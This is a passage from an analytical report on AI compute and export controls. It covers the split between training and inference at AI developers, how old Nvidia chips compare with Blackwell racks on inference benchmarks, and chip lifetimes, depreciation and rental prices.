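| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million on research and development, of which 22.6% on final runs | Total disclosed, share estimated (Denain and Wu) |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million on research and development, of which 12.3% on final runs | Total disclosed, share estimated (Denain and Wu) |
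| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion on research and development, $2.7 billion on serving customers | Press reports, serving cost inferred (Epoch AI) |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion, most of it on research and development, less than a third on serving customers | Total disclosed, division estimated (Downing) |

The shares for final runs are rough. A single video model accounts for about 40 percent of MiniMax's estimated training compute, and without that family of models, the company's final-run share falls to 12.2 percent. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs make up a larger share of operations than of spending.

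There is no sign in the Anthropic figures that serving users is taking computing away from development. Serving took about 40 percent of the company's spending on computing in 2025 and less than a third in the first half of 2026, although the two years' categories may not match exactly. Epoch AI is uncertain how Google and Meta divide their computing. The many chips outside the leading laboratories may also be divided differently.

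None of these accounts gives inference's total share of computing, because much inference happens during research and development. This includes attempts for reinforcement learning, generating synthetic training data, testing unfinished models, and running the AI agents that write code for the developers' own researchers. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of such agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. No company can sustain that rate, and the data do not show what share of OpenAI's chips the agents occupy. But if a developer uses 30 percent of its computing to serve customers, inference exceeds half of the total if it makes up more than about 29 percent of the rest. The claim that most computing at the leading developers is now inference is therefore plausible, but nobody outside the companies has measured it.

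### Does inference replace pre-training?

Ord expects chip export controls to become less effective at limiting the spread of AI, because more companies can supply inference than can host an enormous training run. This would follow if inference at deployment replaced pre-training, since a developer could then stop buying large clusters and improve its products with the chips it had. So far, the leading developers have added inference while still expanding everything else.

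Anthropic spent more on computing for research and development in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Its total for the third quarter was nearly $10 billion, more than for the previous two quarters combined (Josh You, 2026, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year, outpacing OpenAI’s 3x*). If a budget quadruples every year, spending on pre-training can double annually even as its share halves, so a falling share would not show that developers need smaller clusters. Grok 4 also fits this pattern if xAI added a round of reinforcement learning as large as the pre-training run without shrinking that run.

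Developers also have a technical reason to buy both. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, models with more training score higher at every level of inference. Villalobos and Atkinson had found that each kind of computing yields less and less if the other stays fixed, so a developer gets the best results by increasing them together. Extra training can also be worthwhile when a developer expects billions of requests. The developer can train a smaller model on more data than the standard rule recommends, which makes training less efficient but answers cheaper. Developers have been moving in this direction. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that models shrink by about 40 percent a year relative to the size the rule would give them. Here training replaces inference, which is the reverse of Ord's example.

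Ord's case for a shift also relied on reports from 2024 that larger pre-training runs brought only modest gains. In the early 2025 version, he considered a future in which pre-trained models stayed at about the level of OpenAI's GPT-4. By October he had raised this to GPT-5. He also thought inference could revive pre-training by supplying better data, in which case developers would want larger clusters again.

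Replacement is more realistic for someone who needs only a few answers, like the group that wants a single pathogen design. Ord warns that extra inference could raise more models to a dangerous level on such tasks. His own account of which tasks benefit limits this worry somewhat, because repeated attempts work best when a computer can recognise success, and a computer cannot fully test a weapon design. However, longer reasoning does not depend on a computer recognising success.

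A developer behind the frontier can also save computing by copying, but only for abilities that the leader already has. If final runs take only 10 to 20 percent of research spending, a follower that learns which ideas work can skip much of the rest. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's statement that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude model to train on. In that case, the inference that produced this training data ran on chips that Anthropic was using. MiniMax's relatively high share for final runs is consistent with such savings, but Z.ai's is not, and three companies are too few to draw a conclusion.

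A developer with a fixed stock of chips has to divide them between serving customers and developing its next model. Bogaart and colleagues report an informal estimate that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to generate them grows three- to fourfold. Anthropic could respond by buying more computing, since its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, nearly twice what it spent on computing. A rival without access to new chips would have to take computing away from research whenever it served more users, even if it earned as much money.

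## Whether older chips run models nearly as well as new ones

A developer cut off from new chips must run all its inference on the chips it already has, so it matters how fast old chips generate text compared with new ones. Somala's case for old chips rests on memory bandwidth, which has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed. If inference speed depended only on bandwidth, old chips would stay close to new ones in speed.

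### How a chip runs a model

A model answers a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it reads the prompt. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the chip can process thousands of tokens together and use each parameter it reads from memory for all of them. As a result, prefill speed is limited by how fast the chip does arithmetic.

During decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time, and the chip reads the parameters again for each token. An H100 can do almost 600 operations on 8-bit numbers in the time it takes to read one such number from memory. When the chip handles a single request, decode needs only about two operations per number read, so its arithmetic units are idle more than 99 percent of the time.

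The stored record of the text so far, called the key-value cache, holds sets of numbers (keys and values) that the model computes for each token and uses when it writes later ones. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026), a set of tests by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the cache for an 8,192-token prompt at about 500 megabytes on DeepSeek R1, whose cache is unusually compact.

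Operators make better use of the chip by batching, which means handling many requests in the same step so that the chip reads the parameters only once for all of them. It must still read each request's cache separately. A larger batch therefore produces more text in total, but every user waits longer for the next token.

A comparison of two chips means little unless it fixes the speed each user gets, because a system's total output can fall steeply as that speed rises. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) cites November results for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system. With 1,536 requests at once, the system generated 48,929 tokens a second, or 32 for each user. With five requests, each user got 161 tokens a second, five times as many, but the total fell 98 percent to 804.

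### Why old chips looked close to par

Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters at one byte each, or 70 GB in total. Every decoding step has to read all of them, so the number of steps a chip can make per second is at most its memory bandwidth divided by 70 GB. The table gives this limit for three generations of Nvidia chips, using figures from Nvidia's data sheet for the A100, Nvidia's page on the H100 and SemiAnalysis's entry for the GB200.

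| | A100 | H100 | GB200 (one chip) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 80 GB | 80 GB | 186 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.04 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 8.0 TB/s |
| 16-bit operations per second | 312 trillion | 989 trillion | 2,500 trillion |
| 8-bit operations per second | 624 trillion | 1,979 trillion | 5,000 trillion |
| H100e | 0.32 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Most decoding steps per second, 70 GB of parameters | 29 | 48 | 114 |

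(Nvidia's page on the H100 prints arithmetic speeds twice as high. Those apply only when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros in a set pattern.)

The A100 has less than a third of the H100's arithmetic speed but 61 percent of its bandwidth. That fits the estimate of 60 to 70 percent for a chip one generation old in Somala's 2025 ChinaTalk essay. Somala added that older chips often give more inference for the money. Patel and Nishball (2024) provide some support for this in *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*, where they judged the H100's gain per dollar over the A100 to be poor because Nvidia had raised the price so much.

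In the next generation, Blackwell, memory bandwidth rose almost as much as arithmetic speed. The GB200 has 2.5 times the H100's arithmetic speed and 2.4 times its bandwidth, so the H100 reads memory at only 42 percent of the new chip's rate. If inference speed depended only on how fast a chip reads the parameters from memory, $q$, the work new chips do per H100e relative to older ones, would be 0.52 for the H100 against the A100 and 0.95 for the GB200 against the H100. Even in that case, a Blackwell chip would be worth nearly its full rating for inference.

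### Room for more users

Bandwidth determines how fast a chip can take each step, but memory size determines how many users it can serve in that step. Let $B$ be the bandwidth, $W$ the size of the parameters, $k$ the size of one request's cache and $n$ the number of requests. A step reads the parameters once and each cache once, so the number of steps per second, which is also the number of tokens each user gets per second, is

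$$s = \frac{B}{W + nk}$$

The total output is then

$$ns = \frac{B - sW}{k}$$

and everything has to fit in the chip's memory $M$, so $W + nk$ cannot exceed $M$.

An H100 that holds a model with 70 GB of parameters has 10 GB of memory left, enough for 20 users with a 500 MB cache each. It generates 42 tokens a second for each user, or about 840 a second in total. A GB200 holding the same model has 116 GB left, enough for 232 users at 43 tokens a second each, or about 10,000 a second in total. The GB200 therefore generates about 12 times as many tokens a second with 2.4 times the memory bandwidth.

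If each user wants 47 tokens a second, the GB200 generates nearly 80 times as many tokens as the H100. The H100 can make at most 48 steps a second, so at this speed it spends almost all of each step reading parameters and has time to read only two or three users' caches. The GB200 can still serve 200 users. Any comparison at a speed close to the older chip's limit will give a similarly large ratio.

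The operator of the old chips can recover most of the loss by spreading the model over several chips. Eight linked H100s have 640 GB of memory, and the parameters take up only 70 GB. The same formula then gives about 6,000 tokens a second per H100, against about 15,000 per chip for eight GB200s. The ratio is back to 2.5, the same as for their H100e ratings. Real servers do somewhat worse, since the formula leaves out the time chips spend on arithmetic and on exchanging data.

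Old chips can thus perform close to their rating when a model is small compared with the combined memory of the chips joined by fast links, but they fall far short of it when the model fills most of that memory.

### What the tests found

DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 GB at one byte each. An eight-chip H100 server has only 640 GB of memory, so the model has to be split across several servers, which exchange data over a much slower network than the links between chips inside a server. Nvidia sells the GB200 in racks that link 72 chips and have a total of 13.4 TB of memory. The GB300 is a later version of the same rack.

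Patel and colleagues found that GB300 racks ran R1 up to 65 times as fast per chip as H100s when both used 8-bit numbers. The ratio rose to 100 when the GB300s used 4-bit numbers and the H100s stayed at 8-bit. The GB200 was up to 55 times as fast as the H100, at 75 tokens a second per user. Both Blackwell chips count as about 2.5 H100e, so the ratios per H100e are about 26, 40 and 22.

These are the largest ratios in the tests. The hundredfold ratio was measured at 116 tokens a second per user, near the H100s' limit. Blackwell racks cost more, so their advantage per dollar was smaller. They produced 9.7 times as many tokens per dollar as the H100s at 40 tokens a second per user, and 65 times as many at 116.

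Nvidia provided access to the hardware for the tests, and its engineers tuned the settings for both Blackwell and Hopper, the H100's generation. Nvidia has more reason to perfect the settings of the chips it is trying to sell, but SemiAnalysis publishes its code and gave the H100s the same main optimisations as the new racks. Further tuning would probably have gained little on the old chips. A server of H200s, which are H100s with more and faster memory, ran R1 no faster in early 2026 than four months earlier. Patel and colleagues attribute this to software that was already close to the chip's theoretical limit. Over the same months, output per chip doubled at some speeds on the B200, the version of Blackwell that Nvidia sells in servers of eight.

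SemiAnalysis publishes newer results online as costs per million tokens. The table uses three of its comparisons: *MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 — GB200 NVL72 vs H100 Performance per Dollar*, *DeepSeek R1 — GB200 NVL72 vs H100 Performance per Dollar* and *DeepSeek R1 — GB300 NVL72 vs H100 Performance per Dollar*. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of owning a chip at $1.17 an hour for the H100, $1.86 for the GB200 and $2.31 for the GB300. Multiplying the newer chip's advantage per dollar by the ratio of its hourly cost to the H100's gives its advantage per chip, and dividing that by 2.5 gives $q$.

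| Model and new system | Tokens per second per user | Tokens per dollar, relative to H100 | Tokens per H100e, relative to H100 ($q$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5/M2.7, GB200 | 50 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| | 71 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| | 91 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek R1, GB200 | 54 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| | 77 | 16 | 10 |
| | 100 | 20 | 12 |
| DeepSeek R1, GB300 | 40 | 15 | 12 |
| | 70 | 23 | 18 |
| | 99 | 49 | 38 |

On the MiniMax model, GB200 tokens cost 55 to 69 percent less than H100 tokens. The gap is much smaller than on R1, but $q$ is still above 1 in every row. The R1 values are less certain. SemiAnalysis notes that when a system runs prefill on one group of chips and decode on another, the cost figures count only one group, so comparisons with systems that run both on the same chips are inexact.

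The rows also differ in the mix of reading and writing. The GB200 tests used about 8,000 tokens of prompt for every 1,000 of answer, and the GB300 tests used equal amounts. Old chips did worse in the tests with more writing, where they should have done best if slow progress in memory protected them. At 70 to 77 tokens a second, $q$ was 18 with equal amounts and 10 with long prompts. The GB300 is a better chip than the GB200, but Patel and colleagues found that it generates tokens at most 1.5 times faster with 8-bit numbers, which is too little to explain the whole difference.

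Other models fall in between or close to MiniMax. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · Performance per Dollar* puts the GB300's cost per token 80 percent below the H100's on a model with 397 billion parameters, which makes $q$ about 4. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which is small enough to run on one H100, Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) estimated in *InferenceMAX™* that B200s generated three times as many tokens per megawatt as H100s at 90 tokens a second per user, and seven times as many at 180. If a data centre's total power rises in proportion to its chips' power, $q$ is about 2 at the lower speed and 4.4 at the higher one.

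A fleet of 100,000 H100s has the same H100e count as 40,000 GB200s. Based on these costs, it can do the work of about 20,000 GB200s on the MiniMax model at 50 tokens a second. On R1, it matches about 8,700 at 54 tokens a second and about 3,200 at 100 tokens a second. Li's index implies a value of roughly 2.25 for the whole stock, which is close to the results for the smaller models. That value may therefore understate how much new chips add for operators who mostly run very large models.

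### Experts, links and number formats

R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, as most frontier models now are. Many of its layers contain 256 blocks of parameters, called experts, and the model selects eight in each of these layers for each token. It therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token. But different users' tokens go to different experts, so processing a large batch requires nearly all the experts.

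An operator can spread the experts over many chips, which engineers call wide expert parallelism. With eight chips, each one holds 32 experts per layer, while with 64 chips, each holds four, which leaves far more memory for caches. Each expert also receives tokens from eight times as many users, so each read of its parameters processes eight times as many tokens.

Splitting a model's experts across chips requires fast links, because the chips must send tokens to the right experts and collect the results at every layer that has experts. In a Blackwell rack, all 72 chips can do this at 900 gigabytes a second. H100s have fast links only within groups of eight, and between servers a chip typically gets 50 to 100 gigabytes a second.

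Comparing the B200 with the GB200 shows how much the links matter, because the two have nearly the same processor but the B200 comes in groups of eight. Patel and colleagues found that at 60 tokens a second per user, a GB200 running R1 generated almost three times as many tokens as a B200. At 130, it had almost no advantage, because high speeds require small batches, which send little data and fit on eight chips. At 200 tokens a second, the rack can be a disadvantage. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* lists DeepSeek V4 Pro at $1.41 per million tokens on an eight-chip server of B300s, the newer Blackwell chip, against $2.10 on a GB300 rack and $5.92 on a GB200 rack.

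This explains why the gap narrows as speed rises on MiniMax but widens on R1. MiniMax has about 230 billion parameters, so it fits in one H100 server with plenty of room, and the H100s don't have to use the slow network between servers. As the required speed rises, the rack gradually loses the benefit of its size. On R1, the H100s must use that network, and its messages take up a growing share of each step as the steps get shorter. The H100 system in the comparison with the GB200 handles about 95 requests at once at 54 tokens a second, but only 16 at 100 tokens a second.

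Number formats widen the gap. Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which take up half the memory of 8-bit ones and double the peak arithmetic speed. An H100 can store parameters in four bits but has to expand them before it calculates. Four-bit numbers raised the GB300's greatest advantage from 65 to 100. R1 lost very little accuracy with them, although Patel and colleagues measured this on school mathematics problems that are too easy to reveal much. All the results in the table above use 8-bit numbers on both sides, so the H100's lack of 4-bit arithmetic did not affect them.

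Better software can help every chip get around the bandwidth limit. With multi-token prediction, the model predicts several tokens ahead and then checks them all in one step. If three are right, one read of the parameters produces at least three tokens. Checking uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle. On a GB300 rack generating 150 tokens a second per user, this reduced R1's cost from $2.35 per million tokens to $0.11. Patel and colleagues also used the technique on the H100s, and the largest ratios they report already include its effect.

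### Train on the old chips, serve on the new

Operators used to expect to train models on their newest chips and later move those chips to less demanding inference work. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, from spring 2026, describes nearly the reverse, in which large mixture-of-experts models run best on GB300 racks while H100s can offer the best value for training. Demand for training and inference was high enough to push up H100 rental prices.

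Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, calculated that a GB200 costs about 1.6 times as much to own and run as an H100. The GB200's peak arithmetic speed is 2.5 times as high, so if both chips reached the same share of their peak, it would do about 1.6 times as much training per dollar. The H100 does more training per dollar only if the GB200's utilisation is less than 63 percent of the H100's.

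In August 2025, it was easy to imagine a GB200 doing worse than an H100. No developer had yet completed a large training run on GB200 racks, because the links between the chips kept failing and the software was immature. Meanwhile, better software had raised H100 utilisation from 34 percent to 54 percent during 2024, in tests that trained a model the size of GPT-3 on 128 chips. A GB200 would do worse than an H100 at 54 percent only if its own utilisation stayed below 34 percent.

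Patel and Nishball expected the racks to improve considerably within months, so the H100's advantage may have been temporary. Nvidia has since reported large gains in training speed for the GB300 over the GB200, but it did not compare either with the H100 there. Even if the GB200 reaches its full advantage, it does only 1.6 times as much training per dollar, compared with 2.2 to 20 times as much inference in the tests above. Someone who has only H100s is therefore further behind, chip for chip, in serving large models than in pre-training them. Reinforcement learning lies in between, since much of it is inference.

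### Work that can wait

On the largest models, the H100 does better when users accept slow output. Slow output is acceptable when nobody is reading it as it appears, such as when a developer generates training data, grades an unfinished model's answers or sorts a large collection of documents overnight. It is more of a problem in reinforcement learning, because each training step may have to wait for the model's slowest attempt.

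Serving each user more slowly lets a chip produce more tokens in total, but only up to a point. An H100 can read its entire memory 42 times a second. Once that memory is full of parameters and caches, the chip cannot take on more requests, so making users wait longer does not increase its total output. Arithmetic and communication make each generation step slower than a full memory read, but the same limit applies. Chen and colleagues found that, even at about 35 tokens a second per user, a GB200 rack produced R1's tokens for a quarter of the cost of any other system they tested. They had not yet spread the model over several of the older servers, so the true gap may have been smaller.

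Slow output is a bigger problem for agents than it might appear. An agent that has to write a million tokens in sequence takes 14 hours at 20 tokens a second and less than three hours at 100. If it is repairing a server or working on one stage of a research project, other work may have to wait for it. An operator can make up the lost output by running more agents in parallel, but that does not finish any one task sooner.

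Tests from 2026 don't support the prediction that the long texts agents work with would favour old chips because reading the cache would remain the bottleneck. AgentPerf, a benchmark by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures how many agents a system can run at a set speed. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model of 1.6 trillion parameters, GB300 racks ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as H200s, according to Nvidia, and were far ahead at both 20 and 60 tokens a second. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200, which makes $q$ about 16. Memory is again a likely reason. Even at half a byte per parameter, the model fills 800 GB of the roughly 1,130 GB in an H200 server, and each agent needs its own large cache.

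By November, the comparison no longer included Hopper chips. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* covers only Blackwell and a rival chip from AMD. Even some Blackwell servers now cannot run the largest models quickly. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1,400 GB at half a byte each. Eight B200s have 1,440 GB of memory and cannot reach 100 tokens a second per user on this model, but the B300, which has more memory, can.

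Blackwell may soon be the old generation. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports Nvidia's own measurements, in which Vera Rubin did up to 30 times as much agentic coding work per megawatt as the GB300, a Blackwell system. As with the H100, the largest ratio probably comes from a speed that the older system can barely reach, so the typical gain will be smaller.

None of this prevents someone from running a large model slowly on old chips. Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters would fit on 18 H100s, and three ordinary servers would leave about 500 GB for caches. A group that needs only a few answers mainly has to fit the model in memory, which has become harder. R1 needed two such servers in 2025, and the leading open-weight model of late 2026 needs three, even though each parameter takes half the space.

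## How long installed chips stay in use

Slow chips still add to a country's inference capacity as long as someone keeps them running. A chip's physical life ends when it breaks beyond repair. Its economic life ends when its output is worth less than the power, space and upkeep it needs, or when a replacement would earn more in the same place. Either event takes the chip out of its owner's fleet and raises the retirement rate in the stock-flow equation.

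Accounting life is the number of years over which a company spreads a chip's purchase price in its books. A company that pays $30,000 for an H100 can record an expense of $5,000 a year for six years or $10,000 a year for three. The choice changes the company's reported profit but not how the chip runs.

### How often chips break

People often say that AI chips last at most three years under heavy use. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, the blogger Sean Goedecke traced the claim to an anonymous investor's post on Twitter. The post quoted an unnamed Google engineer, who had probably given a paid interview to a research service for investors.

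The longest good record comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran 18,688 Nvidia GPUs from 2012. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020) covers more than 100,000 GPU-years. Goedecke reads its survival curves as showing that more than 95 percent of the best-cooled GPUs still worked after three years. After six years, more than 90 percent still worked in the coolest positions and more than 60 percent in the warmest. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which ran Titan, traced many of the losses to a resistor on the circuit boards that began to corrode in 2016. It also found that boards failed more often where they ran hot or were heavily used.

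Titan is an uncertain guide to newer chips because they run hotter. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the H100 at 700 watts and the Blackwell chips at 1,000 to 1,200. A December 2025 AFP story carried by SpaceDaily cited an annual failure rate of 9 percent from Meta's training of a Llama model. That rate probably counts interruptions to the training run, many of which leave the chip usable.

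More recent data from Meta allow a rough estimate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. If each server held eight GPUs, that is about ten interruptions a year per 100 GPUs. Faults in the GPU or its memory caused just under a third of them. Another 18 percent came from devices on the servers' internal connections, and some of those devices were GPUs. The chips themselves therefore caused about three to five interruptions a year per 100 GPUs.

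Some of those chips returned to use immediately. When part of an H100's memory fails, the driver can close off the damaged section and leave the rest usable. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites a study of 19 large training jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures. In another study, of 256 GPUs, the figure was 73 percent. *Leto* also cites evidence that uncorrectable memory errors are 3.2 times as frequent on H100s as on A100s, possibly because the H100s had more memory. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta handled faults in 24,000 A100s that were busy more than 80 percent of the time. Meta removed servers from the pool when they failed a health check and returned them once technicians had fixed them.

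Old chips can be dependable. For *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) bought 128 second-hand V100s, a model from two generations before the H100, and ran them for a year. They recorded 58 incidents and fixed 50 with a reset. They had to replace eight parts: five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU. They had tested the chips beforehand and rejected the weak ones, so an unscreened batch would have done worse.

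A holder cut off from the manufacturer may have more trouble with repairs. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month at IBM, where the vendor had to repair many of the faults. If nobody could repair any failures, a fleet would lose 22 to 46 percent of its capacity in a year at those rates. That is a worst case, since technicians can replace ordinary parts and combine two broken servers into one that works. How long chips physically last therefore depends partly on access to spare parts and skilled staff.

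### The dispute over depreciation

Cloud companies have lengthened the period over which they depreciate their servers. Amazon moved from three years to four in January 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025), and by 2025 the large cloud companies mostly used five or six. In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the American housing collapse of 2008, accused them of inflating their profits this way. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines* reports that Burry expected the chips to be obsolete in two or three years, and that Amazon had moved towards a shorter schedule.

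Burry's accounting charge rested on a claim about the chips' economic life. Bitcoin mining offers a precedent. DSHR's Blog (2025) cites an estimate that mining machines had an economic life of 16 months, because more efficient ones kept coming onto the market, while their owners wrote them off over five years.

Nvidia defended a chip life of four to six years. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) summarises a fuller reply from the research firm Alpine Macro. It said that better software had made the A100 two to three times as fast as at launch, and that Google was still running seven- and eight-year-old chips of its own design at full utilisation. Most importantly, demand was growing for inference, where "chip quantity can substitute for cutting-edge quality". Demand from China, including its black market, would also absorb old chips.

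In Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (December 2025), Mihir Kshirsagar, who runs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, disputed the argument that old chips are reused for inference. He reasoned that if they were, people would pay well to rent them. But H100 rents had fallen from a peak of more than $8 an hour to $2.10, and A100s rented for $1.35. He concluded that rents had dropped to operating costs plus a small margin. He also expected owners short of electricity to replace old chips early, because new ones earn more per kilowatt.

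Rents did fall, but $2.10 an hour was well above the cost of running the chip. If an H100 draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the power costs 14 cents an hour. That rent was profitable even after counting the full cost of owning an H100, which SemiAnalysis puts at $1.17 an hour.

### What happened to rents

SemiAnalysis found that rents on one-year H100 contracts then rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Some customers renewed at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier, and some signed for another four years.

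H100 rents continued to rise unevenly through the autumn. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported that they rose 22 percent in one month on Ornn, a trading platform for computing. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) shows that two measures of H100 rent were far apart in October.

| Date | What the figure measures | H100 rent per hour | Reported by |
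|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | One-year contracts | $1.70 | SemiAnalysis |
| 17 December 2025 | Silicon Data's rental rate | $2.10 | Princeton CITP |
| March 2026 | One-year contracts | $2.35 | SemiAnalysis |
| August 2026 | Ornn's cloud rate | $2.69 | 정 |
| 7 September 2026 | Ornn's cloud rate | $3.28 | 정 |
| Mid-October 2026 | Index of actual transactions | $2.74 | EconoTimes |
| 12–18 October 2026 | Median of 36 advertised rates | $3.53 | EconoTimes |

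These figures do not form a single series, since rents vary with the length of the contract and the number of chips. The indices even moved in opposite directions in early 2026. According to 华商网's *英伟达H200租赁价暴涨143%* (2026), data from the investment firm a16z show H100 rents falling by about 23 percent to a low in the first quarter, when SemiAnalysis's contract prices were climbing. The a16z data then show a strong rebound in April and May, and by October H200 rents were 143 percent higher than at the start of the year. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that H100 and H200 rents were still rising in the last week of November.

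Owners also kept older chips in service. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's release. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* adds that CoreWeave had earlier rented out a batch of H100s again at 95 percent of the original price. In February 2026 Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud division, said the division had never retired a working A100, according to Fintool. Both companies have an interest in old chips looking valuable. A public institution with less at stake also keeps its chips for years. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) describes the French supercomputer Jean Zay, whose GPUs do intensive work for five to six years and then lighter work for several more.

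Burry and Kshirsagar were therefore wrong about the H100 and A100, at least up to late 2026. It is harder to tell whether inference kept the chips in use. Garman's example was customers who run scientific calculations and need more numerical precision than Blackwell chips offer.

### Why rents are weak evidence of usefulness

The rent of an old chip depends on what customers would have to pay to rent a newer one. Suppose a B200 does three times the work of an H100. If B200s rent for $4 an hour, no customer should pay more than $1.33 for an H100. If a shortage pushes the B200's rent to $8, an H100 is worth up to $2.67 an hour, although it works no faster than before.

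Something like this happened in 2026. SemiAnalysis reports that contract prices for ordinary server memory rose four- to fivefold in a year. Server makers raised their prices by more than the memory cost them, and some cloud operators postponed or abandoned new data centres. Customers who could not get Blackwell chips rented H100s. Shortages of power and data-centre space can have the same effect, and 华商网 points out that a16z's data leave out both.

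An old chip's rent can also rise while falling further behind a newer chip's. Figures from the investor Tomasz Tunguz show that a B200 cost 28 cents an hour more to rent than an H200 in November 2025, but $1.80 more by April 2026. In September the H100 rented for about half as much as a B200, roughly in line with its arithmetic speed. On large models it generates far less than half as much text as a B200, so its rent probably also reflects its use for training, small models and scientific work.

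Low prices can also mislead, by making old chips look less useful than they are. The V100 cost $10,000 at launch. Cao and colleagues paid about $200 for each one in 2024, and by March 2026 the price was $60. Yet their cluster could run a model with 70 billion parameters, far too large for any one of the chips. It used about 30 times as much electricity per token as H100s, but at American prices that electricity cost about 20 cents per million tokens, while a commercial provider charged 88 cents.

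### When to replace a working chip

Suppose a data centre has 10 megawatts of power for its chips and cannot get more. It uses all of this power to run about 14,300 H100s, which draw 700 watts each. Each H100 earns $2 an hour, or $2.86 an hour per kilowatt. The operator can buy B200s, which draw about 1,000 watts each. Cao and colleagues put the price of a B200 at $75,000, including a share of the server, which comes to $1.71 an hour over five years.

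Let $v$ be what a chip earns in an hour, $w$ its power in kilowatts and $c$ the hourly cost of buying the new chip. Replacing the old chips pays if

$$\frac{v_{\text{new}} - c}{w_{\text{new}}} > \frac{v_{\text{old}}}{w_{\text{old}}}$$

The price of electricity does not affect whether the operator should keep its H100s, because the site uses all its power either way. What the operator paid for them does not matter either, since that money is already spent.

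Chen and colleagues estimated that, when running gpt-oss-120b at 90 tokens a second per user, B200s generate three times as many tokens per megawatt as H100s. If a token sells for the same price whichever chip produces it, the B200s earn $8.57 an hour per kilowatt. After the cost of buying them, they earn $6.86, which is still more than twice what the H100s earn. An operator that spent $750 million on 10,000 B200s would recover the money from the extra revenue in about 18 months. Replacing 14,300 working H100s would therefore make sense, as Kshirsagar predicted.

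At the rents of September 2026, the decision was much closer. An H100 at $3.28 earned $4.69 an hour per kilowatt. A B200 at $6.75 earned $5.04 after its purchase cost, or 7 percent more, and a month of lost business during the changeover would have cancelled the first year's gain. The operator also had to find B200s for sale. By the end of November, EconoTimes reported the B200 at $9.52 on an index of implied prices. If that figure is comparable, an H100 would have to rent for nearly $5.50 to match the B200's earnings per kilowatt after purchase cost. Operators could begin retiring chips early again as soon as new ones are easy to buy.

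Retiring chips from one data centre does not always shrink the world's stock. Their owner can sell them to someone with spare electricity, as the owners of the V100s in Cao and colleagues' paper did.

Now put the same data centre in a country that cannot buy new chips. The operator's only alternative to an old H100 is an empty slot, so it is worth keeping as long as

$$v_{\text{old}} > \text{power} + \text{space} + \text{repairs}$$

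Power for an H100 costs 14 cents an hour, and space and repairs cost about the same, so the chip is worth running if it earns 30 cents an hour. That is less than a tenth of its September rent, so in most cases the operator will keep its H100s running until they break.

China is between these two cases, because it can buy Huawei's chips and smuggled Nvidia ones. ChinaTalk, quoted in *GPU Useful Life*, estimates that data-centre GPUs in China last three years, but adds that this may only be the point at which upgrading becomes cheaper. Scarcer supply would delay that point, and there are signs that supply did become scarcer. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* cites a Financial Times report that Chinese smugglers' prices for restricted Nvidia chips more than doubled between January and June 2026.

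A supply control therefore keeps old chips in use longer, because the holder can't get the replacements that would have made them uneconomic. How much the extra years matter depends on how fast the holder's stock could otherwise have grown. A country whose purchases keep growing 2.5-fold a year loses little by scrapping its oldest chips, because they are a tiny part of its fleet. A holder that has bought nothing for four years has only old chips, but if 5 percent of them fail for good each year, it still has 81 percent of its original capacity. That may be plenty for a fixed task, although the holder's share of the world's stock has kept shrinking.

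## Whether scattered chips can do the work of a large cluster

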